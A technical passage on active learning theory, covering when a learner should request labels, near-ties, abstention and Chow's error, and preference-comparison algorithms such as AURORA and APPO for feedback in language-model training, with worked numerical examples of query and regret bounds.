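Let η be the error rate of the best classifier. If the disagreement coefficient θ is small, the agnostic method of Gelbhart and El-Yaniv requests a number of labels over T items of order η·T plus a term that grows as a power of ln T. The first term is the larger once T is well above 1/η. Each surviving classifier can be wrong on about a share η of the items, and these may not be the items the best classifier gets wrong, so the two may disagree on as much as 2η of the items. For a cut-off with θ = 2 and η = 10%, the bound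 on the probability of a query therefore never falls below θ · 2η = 40%.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv give an example in which a learner cannot avoid such queries if it must match every best classifier whenever it skips a query. The items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is always "no". The class has only two classifiers. One labels the lowest 5% of items "yes", and the other labels the highest 5% "yes". They have the same error rate, so no number of labels can show that either is better. The learner therefore never stops querying the 10% of items on which they disagree, even though people always label correctly. If the class also contained the classifier that labels every item "no", the learner would soon eliminate the other two.

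Realizability is especially valuable when people are noisy but consistent. Suppose the less likely of two labels comes up 10% of the time on every item, so η is 10% and the gap is 0.8. For a million items, the leading term of the agnostic bound is 100,000, while Rθ/g_0² in the running example is about 2,200. The second figure is smaller because it relies on the true scores being in the class and on no item being a near-tie, conditions the agnostic bound does not use.

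*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) gives conditions under which choosing which examples to label is better than labelling a random sample. With error-free labels, choosing clearly helps if the star number is far below d/e, where e is the target error rate and d here measures the complexity of the class. With label noise and a hard margin of g_0, it helps if the star number is far below g_0·d/e. For d = 10 and a target error rate of 1%, d/e is 1,000, and g_0·d/e is 200 when g_0 = 0.2.

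*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives the first analysis of the coefficient for decision trees. It shows that the number of labels grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size if no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and the data has a regular, grid-like structure. Relaxing either condition can make the number grow as a power of the dataset's size.

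Their learner aims for an error rate within a factor of 1 + κ of the best, for a small κ chosen in advance. This goal reduces the number of extra labels that noise requires. The lower bound of (η/e)² labels, from the start of the report, applies to a learner that must come within e of the best error rate. If e is κ·η, the bound becomes 1/κ², or 100 labels for κ = 0.1, whether the best tree errs on 1% or 10% of the items.

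A learner may also have to do well on several distributions, for example on items from k groups of users. In a construction from *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025), every distribution has a coefficient of at most θ, but the class has a star number of kθ. The proof shows what a learner can miss in its first kθ/20 queries, which is 100 queries for 20 groups and a coefficient of 100. The number of labels grows with kθ, so the total can be large even when the coefficient within each group is small.

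### If the items stop being random

The reductions from random arrival no longer hold if the distribution changes or if someone chooses items in response to the learner. In the cut-off problem, an adversary that always presents the lowest item still in doubt can raise the count from 14 back to 1,000. Website owners who change their pages after seeing how a search engine ranks them could unintentionally have a similar effect.

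The regret bound for SAGE's epoch version still holds under such changes, because its proof needs f* to stay in the version space, and f* does so for any order of items. The query bound fails, and using epochs can then increase the number of queries. Suppose that a new type of item, with features of its own and a gap of 0.5, makes up a tenth of the stream from round 530,000. The current epoch began at round 524,288 and lasts beyond the millionth round. The version space stays fixed during the epoch, so the learner queries all 47,000 items of the new type that arrive by the millionth round. The original SAGE, which updates the width after every label, would stop querying them after about 26,000 labels with the published radius.

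When the distribution shifts, agnostic methods lose their query bounds and may already have eliminated the classifier that is now best. In the agnostic setting, the best classifier is the one with the fewest errors on the current distribution, so a shift can change which classifier is best. Under realizability, f* stays the same because it gives the true scores for every item.

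## When the gap is too small to justify a query

If people split exactly evenly on an item, a learner that follows the gap rule never stops querying items like it. The true gap is zero, so as long as the error bound holds, the estimated gap can't exceed the width and the learner queries. The answers can't improve its choice, because neither candidate is better. Querying near-ties is almost as wasteful, and together these items make up the T_ε term in the query bounds. The learner can avoid most of these queries if it is allowed to accept small losses or decline to choose.

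### What it costs to resolve a near-tie

Suppose people prefer one of two candidates by 51 to 49, but the learner doesn't know which one. The gap g is 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations can stray from its expected value, the majority of n labels favours the wrong candidate with probability at most exp(−n·g²/2). To bring this probability down to 5%, the learner needs

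n = 2·ln 20/0.02² ≈ 15,000 labels.

The inequality is somewhat loose, and a normal approximation gives about 6,800.

When the gap is 0.02, a learner that picks at random between the top two options loses only 0.01 per decision on average, so labels can prevent very little loss. If each label counts as the same loss as a wrong choice on an item where everyone agrees, the 15,000 labels needed for this gap break even only after 1.5 million decisions on items this close. For a gap of 0.2, about 150 labels are enough, and they break even after 1,500 decisions. A gap ten times smaller therefore requires 100 times as many labels and 1,000 times as many decisions to break even.

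No method of choosing items can get around this. Kääriäinen's *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (2006) considers a problem with a single item, whose label is "yes" with probability either 1/2 + e or 1/2 − e. The wrong answer's error rate is 2e above the right answer's, so a learner that must come within e of the best error rate has to find out which case holds. That takes on the order of 1/e² labels, or 10,000 for e = 0.01 and a million for e = 0.001. An active learner does no better here than a passive one, because there is only one item to query.

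Even when near-ties are limited, a learner needs a minimum number of labels. Zhu and Nowak cite a lower bound by Castro and Nowak for problems that satisfy the Tsybakov condition with noise exponent α, where the number of labels must grow at least as fast as (1/e)^(2/(1+α)). To make e ten times smaller, the learner needs 100 times as many labels at α = 0, ten times as many at α = 1 and about five times as many at α = 2. The rates given earlier for SAGE match this bound.

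Kääriäinen concluded that active learning needed a different goal. One option is to stop paying for labels that can prevent only small losses.

### A floor for the width

The learner can do this by adding a second condition to the gap rule, with a tolerance ε chosen in advance. In the notation for two candidates, it makes a query only if

|h_t(x)| ≤ w_t(x) and w_t(x) > ε.

The first condition is the gap rule, and the second puts a floor under the width. A skipped item costs at most ε. If the learner skips it because |h_t(x)| > w_t(x), the pick is right, as before. Otherwise the width is at most ε. If the pick is then wrong, h_t(x) and h*(x) lie on opposite sides of zero, so

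|h_t(x)| + |h*(x)| = |h_t(x) − h*(x)| ≤ w_t(x) ≤ ε.

The loss from a wrong pick is |h*(x)|, which is therefore at most ε.

The T_ε term also disappears from the query bound. Every query now has a width above ε, and the lemma behind the earlier three-way split of the queried rounds limits how often that can happen. It gives

N_T ≤ C·β·dim/ε²,

where C is about 20. The proof for the gap rule needed the lemma at a width of ε/3, which made the constant nine times larger.

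The regret bound stays at ε·T_ε + β/ε, because mistakes that lose more than ε still happen only on queried items. But the learner can no longer choose ε freely afterwards, since the bound now holds only for values at or above the floor.

Suppose that 100,000 of the million items are of one type with a gap of 0.01, and that this type shares no features with the others. With a radius of 138, the width after n labels is about √(138/n). After all 100,000 labels it is 0.037, still larger than the gap, so a learner without a floor queries every item of this type. With a floor of 0.2, the learner stops after 3,450 labels and loses at most 0.01 on each of the other 96,550 items, or 966 in total. With the published radius of 1,630, it stops after about 40,800 labels.

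The floor applies to the width, not the estimated gap. If a learner instead skipped every item with an estimated gap below ε, and all its weights started at zero, every estimated gap would be zero. It would never make a query and would do no better than random guessing.

For a given width, a small estimated gap is in fact a reason to ask. The inequality above limits the loss from a wrong pick to w_t(x) − |h_t(x)|, which is largest when the estimated gap is zero. If the width is 0.5 and the estimated gap is 0.01, skipping the query could lose 0.49. If the estimated gap is 0.45, it could lose only 0.05. The learner can therefore use a single test and query only if

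w_t(x) − |h_t(x)| > ε.

The learner still loses at most ε on a skipped item, and every query still has a width above ε, so both bounds hold. Given the same labels so far, the learner also makes fewer queries. With a floor of 0.2, a width of 0.25 and an estimated gap of 0.10, it skips an item that the two separate conditions would have it query. Setting ε to zero recovers the gap rule, except when the width equals the estimated gap. For K candidates and a general link, 2L·w_t(x) replaces the width and ĝ_t(x) replaces |h_t(x)|.

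### Setting the floor from the price of a label

The learner needs some way to choose ε. Suppose each query has a price c, measured in units of regret, so that c = 1 means a label costs as much as a wrong choice on an item where everyone agrees. Skipped items cost at most ε·T in total. With constants set to one, the two costs add up to at most

ε·T + c·β·dim/ε².

Raising ε increases the first term and reduces the second. The derivative is zero at

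ε = (2c·β·dim/T)^(1/3).

This formula is calculated from the query bound and is not a published theorem. The table applies it to the running example, where β·dim = 138 × 10 = 1,380.

| Price of a label | Floor | Queries | Cost of queries | Loss allowed on skipped items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 326,000 | 32,600 | 65,100 | 97,700 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 70,100 | 70,100 | 140,300 | 210,400 |
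| 10 | 0.30 | 15,100 | 151,100 | 302,200 | 453,300 |

When labels fall to a tenth of their price, the best floor falls by a factor of only about 2.2, and the learner makes 4.6 times as many queries. At the best floor, the loss allowed on skipped items is always twice the cost of the queries. A learner that flips a coin on every item loses at most 500,000, and the total in the last column reaches 500,000 at a price of about 13. Above that price, the bound gives no reason to ask for any labels.

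The floor also falls as the stream gets longer, because each label can then improve more later choices. For a billion items, R rises to about 207 and the best floor at a price of 1 is 0.016. The learner then queries about 8 million items, or 0.8% of the stream, compared with 7% of a million-item stream.

The term ε·T is pessimistic because it counts a loss of ε on every item. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only a share ε of the items can cause such losses, and the term becomes ε²·T. With the regret of β/ε on queried items included, the best floor at a price of 1 rises from 0.14 to 0.19, with about 37,000 queries and a total cost of 75,000. The floor can be higher when near-ties are rarer, because it affects fewer items.

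The floor also depends on the constants. With the published radius and the lemma's factor of 20, the formula sets the floor at 0.87 when the price is 1, so the learner would stop querying while its scores were still almost useless. The formula shows how the floor should change with the price and the length of the stream, but an organisation would have to find the right level by trial.

### COAL's shrinking cut-off

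COAL has a similar condition, a cut-off of 1/√i on the width of a cost range for the i-th item. Because this cut-off shrinks, the total loss it allows grows more slowly than the number of items. A loss of at most 2/√i per item adds up to at most about 4,000 over a million items, while a fixed floor of 0.14 allows up to 140,000.

The shrinking cut-off does not stop COAL from querying near-ties, however. Suppose every item is identical and its two candidates have the same expected cost. With the theoretical tolerance, the plausible range after i labels is about 2√(170,100/i), which is about 825 times the cut-off for every i. COAL would therefore request both costs on every item, which is the worst case that Krishnamurthy and colleagues allow for when they assume nothing about noise. The query bound for a fixed floor has the same problem, because at ε = 1/√T it equals β·dim·T, which is more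 than the number of items.

### Declining to choose

A learner with a floor still has to pick a candidate on every skipped item. Abstention lets it decline at a fixed loss of 1/2 − τ, slightly below the average loss of a coin flip. With τ = 0.01, for example, each abstention counts as 0.49 of an error. The resulting measure is called Chow's error, after C. K. Chow, who analysed it in 1970:

Chow's error = P(the learner chooses and is wrong) + (1/2 − τ)·P(the learner abstains).

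If the learner knew the probabilities, its best policy would be to abstain whenever the probability of "yes" is within τ of 1/2. This means abstaining when the gap is within 2τ, because moving τ of probability from one candidate to the other changes their difference by 2τ. With τ = 0.01, the learner should abstain on splits closer than 51 to 49, and τ = 0.1 corresponds to a gap of 0.2.

In *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy measure the learner's Chow's error against the ordinary error rate of the best classifier in the class, which must always answer. On Kääriäinen's single item, the best classifier errs with probability 1/2 − e. A learner that always abstains has a Chow's error of 1/2 − τ, so its excess is e − τ. Because this is below e, the learner meets the target without requesting any labels.

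Most problems also contain clear items, so the learner must find out where to abstain. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy do this by looking for classifiers that are about equally good but often disagree. Suppose two classifiers each have an error rate of 15% and disagree on 20% of items. With two possible labels, exactly one classifier is right on each disputed item. Since their error rates are equal, each is wrong on half of the disputed items, or 10% of all items. Both are also wrong on another 5%, where they agree. With τ = 0.05, a classifier that abstains on the disputed items has a Chow's error of 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 14%, which is lower than either classifier's error rate.

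The algorithm queries items on which the surviving classifiers disagree, in rounds of doubling length, and uses its data to measure how often any two survivors differ. If they differ often, the algorithm stops and returns a classifier that abstains where two of them disagree. With high probability, this classifier's Chow's error is below the error rate of the best classifier in the class. If they rarely differ, the algorithm continues to the next round, which needs few labels when the disagreement coefficient is small, because the region of disagreement is then small too.

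Abstaining works even if no classifier in the class is right on every item. In Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's example, two equally good classifiers disagree on 10% of items. Abstaining on those items gives a loss of 0.10 × (1/2 − τ), slightly less than each classifier's 5% error rate, so the learner no longer has to choose between them.

Like other disagreement-based methods, the algorithm is hard to compute even for linear classifiers, so Zhu and Nowak assume realizability and use regression instead.

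### The rule of Zhu and Nowak

Their learner computes the lowest and highest probability of "yes" that any surviving model gives to the item. With high probability, the true probability lies in this interval. There are then three possibilities:

- If the whole interval lies within τ of 1/2, the learner abstains without a query.
- If the interval lies entirely on one side of 1/2, the learner chooses without a query.
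- Otherwise, the learner makes a query.

An interval that contains 1/2 and is at most τ long lies within τ of 1/2, so the learner never queries an item whose interval is that short. If the interval for h*(x) extends w_t(x) on either side of h_t(x), the interval for the probability has length w_t(x), so the learner queries x only when w_t(x) > τ.

Suppose the estimated gap is accurate and τ = 0.1. Items with a gap of 0.1 then need the most labels, more than exact ties. For an exact tie, the learner abstains once the width falls to 0.2, which takes 3,450 labels of one type with a radius of 138. For a gap of 0.2, it can choose after about the same number. For a gap of 0.1, it can neither choose nor abstain until the width falls to 0.1, which takes 13,800 labels, and then both decisions are acceptable.

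With probability at least 1 − 2δ, Zhu and Nowak's learner comes within e of the best classifier's error rate after a number of labels of order

(θ·d/τ²) · ln²(θ·d/(e·τ)) · ln(θ·d/(e·τ·δ)),

where θ is the disagreement coefficient for scores and d measures the complexity of the class. The target e appears only inside the logarithms. With θ = d = 10, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, lowering e from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases the bound less than threefold, whereas 1/e² increases 10,000-fold. The learner does have to look at more than 100 times as many items, but it gets no labels for most of them.

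At moderate accuracy, the bound shows no saving. If all constants are one, it falls below the d/e² labels of ordinary passive learning only when e is less than about 0.0005, or one avoidable error in 2,000 items. Part of the improvement comes from abstention alone. Zhu and Nowak note that a passive learner that may abstain needs on the order of 1/(e·τ) labels, again leaving out the complexity of the class. For e = 0.0001 and τ = 0.1, that is 100,000 labels, compared with 100 million without abstention. Choosing which items to label then replaces the remaining factor of 1/e with logarithms.

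A second algorithm by Zhu and Nowak removes even the logarithms for finite classes. It drops the epochs and updates the version space after every label, with a radius that doesn't grow with the length of the stream. However long the stream is, the algorithm needs on the order of dim·ln(|F|/δ)/τ² labels, where dim is the eluder dimension. For 1,000 models, a dimension of 10, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, this is about 9,900 labels, ignoring constants.

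This is the closest published result to the query bound with a floor, and it also holds when an adversary picks the items. The main difference is that each near-tie may add up to ε to the regret with a floor, whereas under Chow's error, abstaining when the label probability is within τ of 1/2 adds nothing, because even the best classifier has an error rate of at least 1/2 − τ there. In his dissertation, Zhu extends the approach to neural networks and again gets exponential savings in labels with abstention.

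### Why the benchmark must not abstain

The savings depend on comparing the learner with a classifier that always answers. If the learner is compared with the best classifier that may also abstain, the lower bound of 1/e² applies again.

Allowing abstention can replace a tie between "yes" and "no" with a tie between "yes" and abstaining that also takes many labels to resolve. Suppose that τ = 0.1, so abstaining incurs a loss of 0.4, and that e = 0.001. An item's probability of "yes" is either 0.598 or 0.602. At 0.598, answering "yes" has an error rate of 0.402, so abstaining is better by 0.002. At 0.602, the error rate is 0.398, so answering "yes" is better by 0.002. To come within 0.001 of the better option, the learner has to distinguish the two cases, which takes on the order of a million labels.

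When the benchmark has to answer, the learner can answer "yes" in both cases and match it exactly. The learner only has to establish that the probability is above 1/2, which takes on the order of 1/τ² labels, or 100 ignoring constants.

Zhu and Nowak attribute the difference to how much the acceptable decisions overlap. When the learner is compared with a classifier that always answers, abstaining is acceptable for probabilities up to about 0.6, and "yes" is acceptable from about 0.5. The learner may do either between 0.5 and 0.6, so an estimate accurate to about τ/2 is enough. When the learner is compared with the best abstaining classifier, the overlap shrinks to an interval around 0.6 whose width is proportional to e.

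### Abstaining only on hard items

A learner could make its task easier by abstaining too often. Zhu and Nowak call abstention proper if the learner abstains only on items whose true probability is within τ of 1/2. Their rule has this property whenever the intervals contain the true probabilities, because it abstains only when the whole interval is within τ of 1/2.

If every gap exceeds a hard margin g_0, the best classifier is in the class and τ is at most g_0/4, Zhu and Nowak's learner never abstains. The earlier algorithm does not have this guarantee. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that, under the same conditions, it abstains on at most a share 4e/g_0 of items. For e = 0.01 and g_0 = 0.2, that bound allows it to abstain on 20% of the items, all of them clear enough to answer.

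Proper abstention also gives a bound on ordinary error if a coin flip replaces each abstention. On an item whose probability is within τ of 1/2, the coin errs at most τ more often than the best answer, so the total excess error is at most e plus τ times the share of such items. Under a hard margin, setting τ to g_0/2 makes that share zero, and the number of labels is of order 1/g_0², up to logarithms and the complexity of the class. Under the Tsybakov condition, setting τ proportional to e^(1/(1+α)) makes the number of labels of order (1/e)^(2/(1+α)), up to logarithms, which matches Castro and Nowak's lower bound. These choices of τ require knowing g_0, or α and its constant, whereas SAGE adapts to them.

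If the number of labels is fixed in advance, this knowledge isn't necessary. For a budget of B labels, Zhu and Nowak set τ in proportion to 1/√B. Ignoring logarithms and constants, τ is 0.1 when θ·d = 100 and B = 10,000, and quadrupling the budget would halve τ.

Chow's error does not measure all the extra work that abstention may create. Zhu and Nowak give the example of medical imaging, where the program would leave hard cases to a human expert. If 100,000 near-ties each go to an expert, experts make 100,000 judgements that the label count leaves out. Those judgements are worthwhile if the experts know more than the people who provided the labels, but they are little better than coin flips if the experts are just as divided.

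### Spending the budget on coin flips

Zhu and Nowak use a simple linear problem to show what can happen without a floor or abstention. Most items have a "yes" probability of exactly 1/2. The rest share a feature that makes their label certain, but the learner doesn't know whether that label is "yes" or "no". If the learner knew that people never disagree on these items, it could find out from a single label.

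The problem is hard for any learner that makes a query whenever its interval for the true probability contains 1/2. The true probability of a coin-flip item is 1/2, so a valid interval always contains it. Zhu and Nowak set the share of clear items to 1/(2B), where B is the label budget. With B = 10,000, one item in 20,000 is clear, and there is about a 61% chance that the first 10,000 items are all coin flips. In that case, the learner uses its whole budget on them and has to guess the label of every clear item.

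The loss in this example is small because a million items contain only about 50 clear ones, and a wrong guess loses all 50. When items arrive in random order, the learner misses the clear ones only if they are rare. But if the first 10,000 items are coin flips and the other 990,000 are clear, the same learner has a 50% chance of being wrong on all 990,000.

A learner with a floor of 0.2 and a radius of 138 would stop querying the coin flips after about 3,450 labels. It would still query the clear items when they appeared, because they have a feature it has not seen and so their width is still large. After about 140 labels on clear items, it could choose correctly on the rest of them. Zhu and Nowak's learner reaches the same result by abstaining on the coin flips.

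Zhu and Nowak also prove a more general version. A hard margin normally rules out near-ties, but their weaker condition allows any number of exact ties, provided that all other gaps exceed g_0. If 300,000 of a million items are exact ties and the others have gaps above 0.2, the bound for SAGE includes all 300,000 in T_ε. Zhu and Nowak's learner still needs only on the order of 1/g_0² labels, up to logarithms and the complexity of the class. The result depends on the class having limited complexity. Zhu and Nowak cite Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao, who found that in nonparametric problems with many exact ties, no active learner can do better than a passive one.

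## When the person compares two candidates instead of naming the best

The query rules so far rely on a person who can name the best candidate or put a cost on one. People often find it easier to say which of two candidates is better, and human feedback for training language models usually takes this form. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies how to keep the number of such comparisons small. Its example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback.

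A comparison involves two candidates, so the learner has to decide both whether to ask and which pair to show. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, and most of them are of little use. For example, comparing the eighth best candidate with the ninth best reveals almost nothing about which is best overall.

### Scores for pairs

For an item x and candidates a and b, the scorer now outputs f(x, a, b), the lead of a over b, as a number between −1 and 1. A link function converts the true lead, f*(x, a, b), into the probability that a person prefers a to b. With the simplest link, this probability is (1 + lead)/2, so a lead of 0.2 again means a split of 60 to 40.

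The Bradley–Terry–Luce model is a common alternative. It gives each candidate a reward, takes the difference between two rewards as the lead, and converts the lead into a preference probability with the logistic function. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no preference in this model can be stronger than 73 to 27.

Sekhari and colleagues assume that a's lead over b is always the negative of b's lead over a, and that preferences never form a cycle. Every model in the class then has a best candidate for every item. The true gap g*(x) is now the best candidate's smallest lead over any other candidate, and g_0 is again a hard margin that every gap exceeds.

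Regret counts both candidates the learner shows. If they trail the best one by 0.2 and 0.5, the round adds 0.7 to the regret. A round adds nothing only if the learner shows the best candidate twice.

### How AURORA chooses a pair

The algorithm is called AURORA, and it comes from the same four researchers as SAGE. In each round it works as follows:

1. It forms the version space as SAGE does, with radius β, from the pairs that people have compared.
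2. It collects the contenders, which are the candidates that at least one surviving model ranks first.
3. If there is one contender, the learner chooses it without a query.
4. If there are several, the learner makes a query. It also computes the width, now the largest disagreement between any two surviving models about the lead of one contender over another, and adds it to a running total.
5. While the total is below √(KT/β), where K is the number of candidates, the learner draws both members of the pair at random from the contenders, each with equal probability.
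6. Once the total reaches that limit, the learner favours candidates that the scorer rates highly.

The decision to ask is the disagreement test described earlier, and the two phases of sampling are like those already described for right-or-wrong answers.

No contender trails the best one by more than the width, so the running total limits the regret from the first phase. In the second phase, the learner draws candidates using inverse-gap weighting. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce case, it assigns probability 1/(K + γg) to each candidate that trails the scorer's leader by g, where γ = √(KT/β), and the remaining probability to the leader. For models without separate rewards, the learner finds suitable probabilities by solving a convex optimisation problem.

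Suppose an item in the running example has four replies, all contenders, and the radius is 138. The limit and γ are then both about 170. If the other three replies trail the leader by 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, the learner draws them about 14%, 3% and 1% of the time, and draws the leader 83% of the time.

The learner draws the two replies independently, so it may pair a reply with itself. This happens on a quarter of queries when it samples four contenders uniformly, and on about 70% with the weights above. These queries are wasted, because every model gives a reply a lead of zero over itself. But drawing independently keeps the expected regret from the second phase at most of order √(KTβ), which is the best possible growth in K and T when gaps may be arbitrarily small.

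### Where the extra factors come from

Under a hard margin, Sekhari and colleagues prove these bounds for AURORA, up to logarithmic factors:

regret ≤ min{ √(KTβ), K²·β²·dim/g_0 },

N_T ≤ min{ T, K³·β³·dim²/g_0² },

where dim is the eluder dimension. The query bound for SAGE has only R·dim/g_0² in the corresponding place.

Part of the difference comes from which pair the learner shows. If there are several contenders, some surviving model ranks another candidate b above the true best candidate a. Under that model, a has no lead over b, but under f* it leads by at least g_0, so the width for this pair is at least g_0. The eluder dimension limits how often the width can be this large, but only for the pair that the person compares. With at most K contenders and uniform sampling, the learner draws the most disputed pair with probability at least 1/K². It may therefore need about K² queries to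 draw that pair once, which gives a bound of order K²·β·dim/g_0² while it samples uniformly.

After the switch, this argument fails. The learner still makes a query whenever there are several contenders, but it may hardly ever draw the pair that would settle the matter. The proof then uses only the fact that there cannot be more than T queries, and shows that T itself must be limited. Under uniform sampling, the widths add up to at most about K²·β·dim/g_0. The switch happens only if they reach √(KT/β), so

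K²·β·dim/g_0 ≥ √(KT/β).

Squaring both sides gives T ≤ K³·β³·dim²/g_0², the expression in the theorem. This expression is the stream length up to which the proof cannot rule out a switch, not an estimate of the number of useful comparisons. On a longer stream, the learner never switches and the smaller bound applies.

For four replies, a radius of 138, a dimension of 10 and g_0 = 0.2, the smaller bound is 552,000 comparisons with constants set to one, but it applies only to streams of more than 420 billion items, even without the proof's constant of 3,136. For a million items, the learner could query all of them without violating the theorem. The regret bound is more useful, because its first term is about 23,500. An earlier method by Saha and Krishnamurthy has the same worst-case regret but queries every item.

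AURORA also runs without a hard margin, and needs no change or knowledge of the gaps. For any tolerance ε, its regret is then at most of order T_ε·β + K²·β²·dim/ε, and

N_T ≤ T_ε²·β/K + K³·β³·dim²/ε².

The squared count of small gaps fits the same reasoning, since each near-tie can add a constant amount to the running total and the squaring step turns that total into a limit on T. In the example with four replies, 170 near-ties among a million items are enough to raise this bound to a million queries, while they would raise the bound for SAGE by only 170.

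### When the person says only whether the pick was right

The person can also say whether the learner's pick is right or wrong, a kind of feedback between naming the best candidate and comparing two. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm for this case, SAGE-Bandit, has the same two phases as AURORA but shows one candidate per query. Under uniform sampling, it therefore shows the most disputed candidate with probability at least 1/K instead of 1/K².

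The switch still leads to squared terms because the learner must use a single pick both to learn and to choose well. To learn, it should try doubtful candidates, but each of those may be a mistake. Sekhari and colleagues show that a second pick resolves this conflict. The learner names two candidates and finds out whether each matches the person's answer. Only one, its actual choice, counts towards regret, so it can use the other purely to learn. It therefore never has to switch, and the squared terms disappear.

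The table uses square loss and leaves out constants and logarithms. The last column is for four candidates, ε = 0.2, a dimension of 10, and R = β = 138.

| What the person provides | Small-gap term | Second term of the query bound | Value of the second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best candidate | T_ε | R·dim/ε² | 34,500 |
| Right or wrong, for two candidates | T_ε | K·R·dim/ε² | 138,000 |
| Right or wrong, for one candidate | T_ε²·R/K | K·R³·dim²/ε² | 26 billion |
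| Which of two candidates is better | T_ε²·β/K | K³·β³·dim²/ε² | 420 billion |

Comparing pairs adds only a factor of K², so most of the increase comes from making the learner explore through its own choices. AURORA's regret counts both candidates in the pair, so exploring with either one can add to its regret. Its designers leave open whether the powers of K can be reduced, but they conjecture that the dependence on the eluder dimension can be. They also expect the disagreement coefficient to replace that dimension when items arrive at random.

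### How many comparisons any learner needs

The lower bounds come from the multi-armed bandit, a problem with K options that have unknown average rewards and no items to tell apart. A learner that sees the rewards of two options can generate a comparison by checking which is higher. Any method that works with comparisons can therefore also solve the bandit problem, so it needs at least as many observations as that problem requires.

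The learner has to check each alternative separately, as in the lower bound based on the star number. If every other option trails the best by g, raising the reward of any one of them by 2g would make it the best. Ruling this out takes on the order of 1/g² observations of that option, so checking all K − 1 alternatives takes on the order of K/g² observations.

Sekhari and colleagues give two versions of the lower bound, with different conditions. One covers every learner whose expected regret is at most of order √(KT) on all problems. For each such learner, there is a problem with gap g = √(K/T) on which it must request on the order of K/g² comparisons. At that gap K/g² equals T, so the learner must query a constant share of the stream. With four candidates and a million items, the gap is 0.002, meaning people split 50.1 to 49.9. The result gives no lower bound on queries at a gap of 0.2.

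The other version holds for any gap g_0. Every learner whose regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem needs at least on the order of K/g_0² comparisons on some problem, provided the stream is long enough. For four candidates and g_0 = 0.2, that is 100 comparisons, ignoring constants. AURORA's bound has the same dependence on the gap, but its dependence on the number of candidates differs greatly, and the lower bound contains neither the radius nor the eluder dimension.

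### Tasks with several steps

Imitation learning uses an expert's choices to train a program for tasks such as driving a car, where each decision affects what the learner faces next. AURORAE, the version of AURORA for this setting, runs a separate copy of AURORA for each of the H steps in an episode. The expert compares two actions by how well the episode would go if the expert took over afterwards, and the learner then carries out one of the two at random. Both bounds grow by a factor of H.

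A learner can do better than the expert when the expert compares two actions. An expert that often picks the wrong action may still recognise which of two actions would leave it in a better position. A learner that takes the better action at every step improves on the expert's usual choices, and Sekhari and colleagues subtract the total improvement from the regret bound. DAgger, which asks the expert to name an action at every step, has no such guarantee when the expert is poor.

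RAVIOLI is the multi-step version of SAGE, so its expert also names an action. Simply applying SAGE at each step would count every near-tie that the learner encounters. This would be a problem in driving, because a learner that makes mistakes gets into emergencies in which even a good driver is unsure what to do. In the bounds for RAVIOLI, T_ε,h counts only the episodes in which someone who always took the expert's most likely action would face a gap of at most ε at step h. Sekhari and colleagues prove that, with square loss,

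regret ≤ H·Σ_h T_ε,h + H·Σ_h R_h/ε²,

up to logarithms, where R_h is the oracle's excess loss at step h. In the query bound, the eluder dimension for each step multiplies R_h.

The learner stays on the expert's path until its first wrong choice. Its unqueried choices are right, so it can leave the path only on a query. If the gap at that query is above ε, the scorer's estimate must be far off, and the radius limits how often that happens. If the gap is at most ε, the near-tie is on the expert's path and T_ε,h already includes it. Each departure affects at most one episode, so it reduces the reward by at most H and leads to at most H further queries, however unclear the later situations are.

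Being able to query the expert matters more when the expert is noisy. Sekhari and colleagues construct a task with H steps in which a learner that has only recordings of the expert needs on the order of 2^H of them, or about a million for 20 steps, even though every gap on the expert's path is at least 0.25. An expert that errs at random seldom stays on its own best path for long, so recordings rarely show the later part of that path.

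In the Cart Pole experiment described earlier, Sekhari and colleagues also tested RAVIOLI's practical version with experts of limited skill. Each expert acted perfectly in one range of cart positions and at random elsewhere. When there were two or more experts, none could balance the pole alone, but the learner could combine their answers by following the expert with the highest confidence under its model. RAVIOLI did better than MAMBA, a method that tries out each expert in a copy of the simulation and also needs to see the rewards. With one expert, RAVIOLI also did better than a learner that received error-free answers at every opportunity, but with several experts that learner did better.

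This is a small test. The task has four measurements and two actions, the networks have four hidden units, and the results appear only as learning curves. It also does not test comparisons, because the experts named actions instead of comparing them. Practical versions of AURORA and AURORAE remained future work.

### Asking only about uncertain pairs

In language-model training, an item is a prompt and the candidates are its possible replies, which are so numerous that a bound that grows with K³ is of little use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes K from the bounds by assuming that a reply's reward is a linear function of d known features. The paper also assumes that prompts arrive at random and that the best reply's reward exceeds every other reply's by at least g_0.

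The APPO algorithm chooses the pair and decides whether to ask for a comparison. It draws a baseline reply at random, then chooses the reply with the highest plausible lead over it. It measures the uncertainty in that lead by the norm of the difference between the two replies' features, weighted by the inverse data matrix, as in the closed form for linear scorers. If the norm is at most a threshold Γ, the learner uses the chosen reply without a query. Otherwise, it replaces the chosen reply with one drawn from its current policy and asks a person to compare the new reply with the baseline.

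The threshold Γ is of order g_0/√d, low enough to keep the possible error in the lead below g_0. A reply chosen without a query therefore trails the best by less than g_0, so it must be the best one, because every other reply is assumed to trail by at least g_0. Ji and colleagues give a regret of order d²/g_0 and a number of queries of order d²/g_0². Neither grows with the length of the stream. For d = 10 and g_0 = 0.2, the second expression gives 2,500 queries with constants set to one. The lemma that bounds the number of queries gives about 182,000 if Γ is exactly g_0/√d and the features and weights have length at most 1.

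APPO decides whether to query from the interval's width alone, like the floor in the previous section but without the gap rule. A wide interval triggers a query even if it lies far from zero, so APPO may query a pair whose order is already clear. Setting the threshold also requires knowing g_0. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, but each trial would need its own labels, as with the learning rates for COAL.

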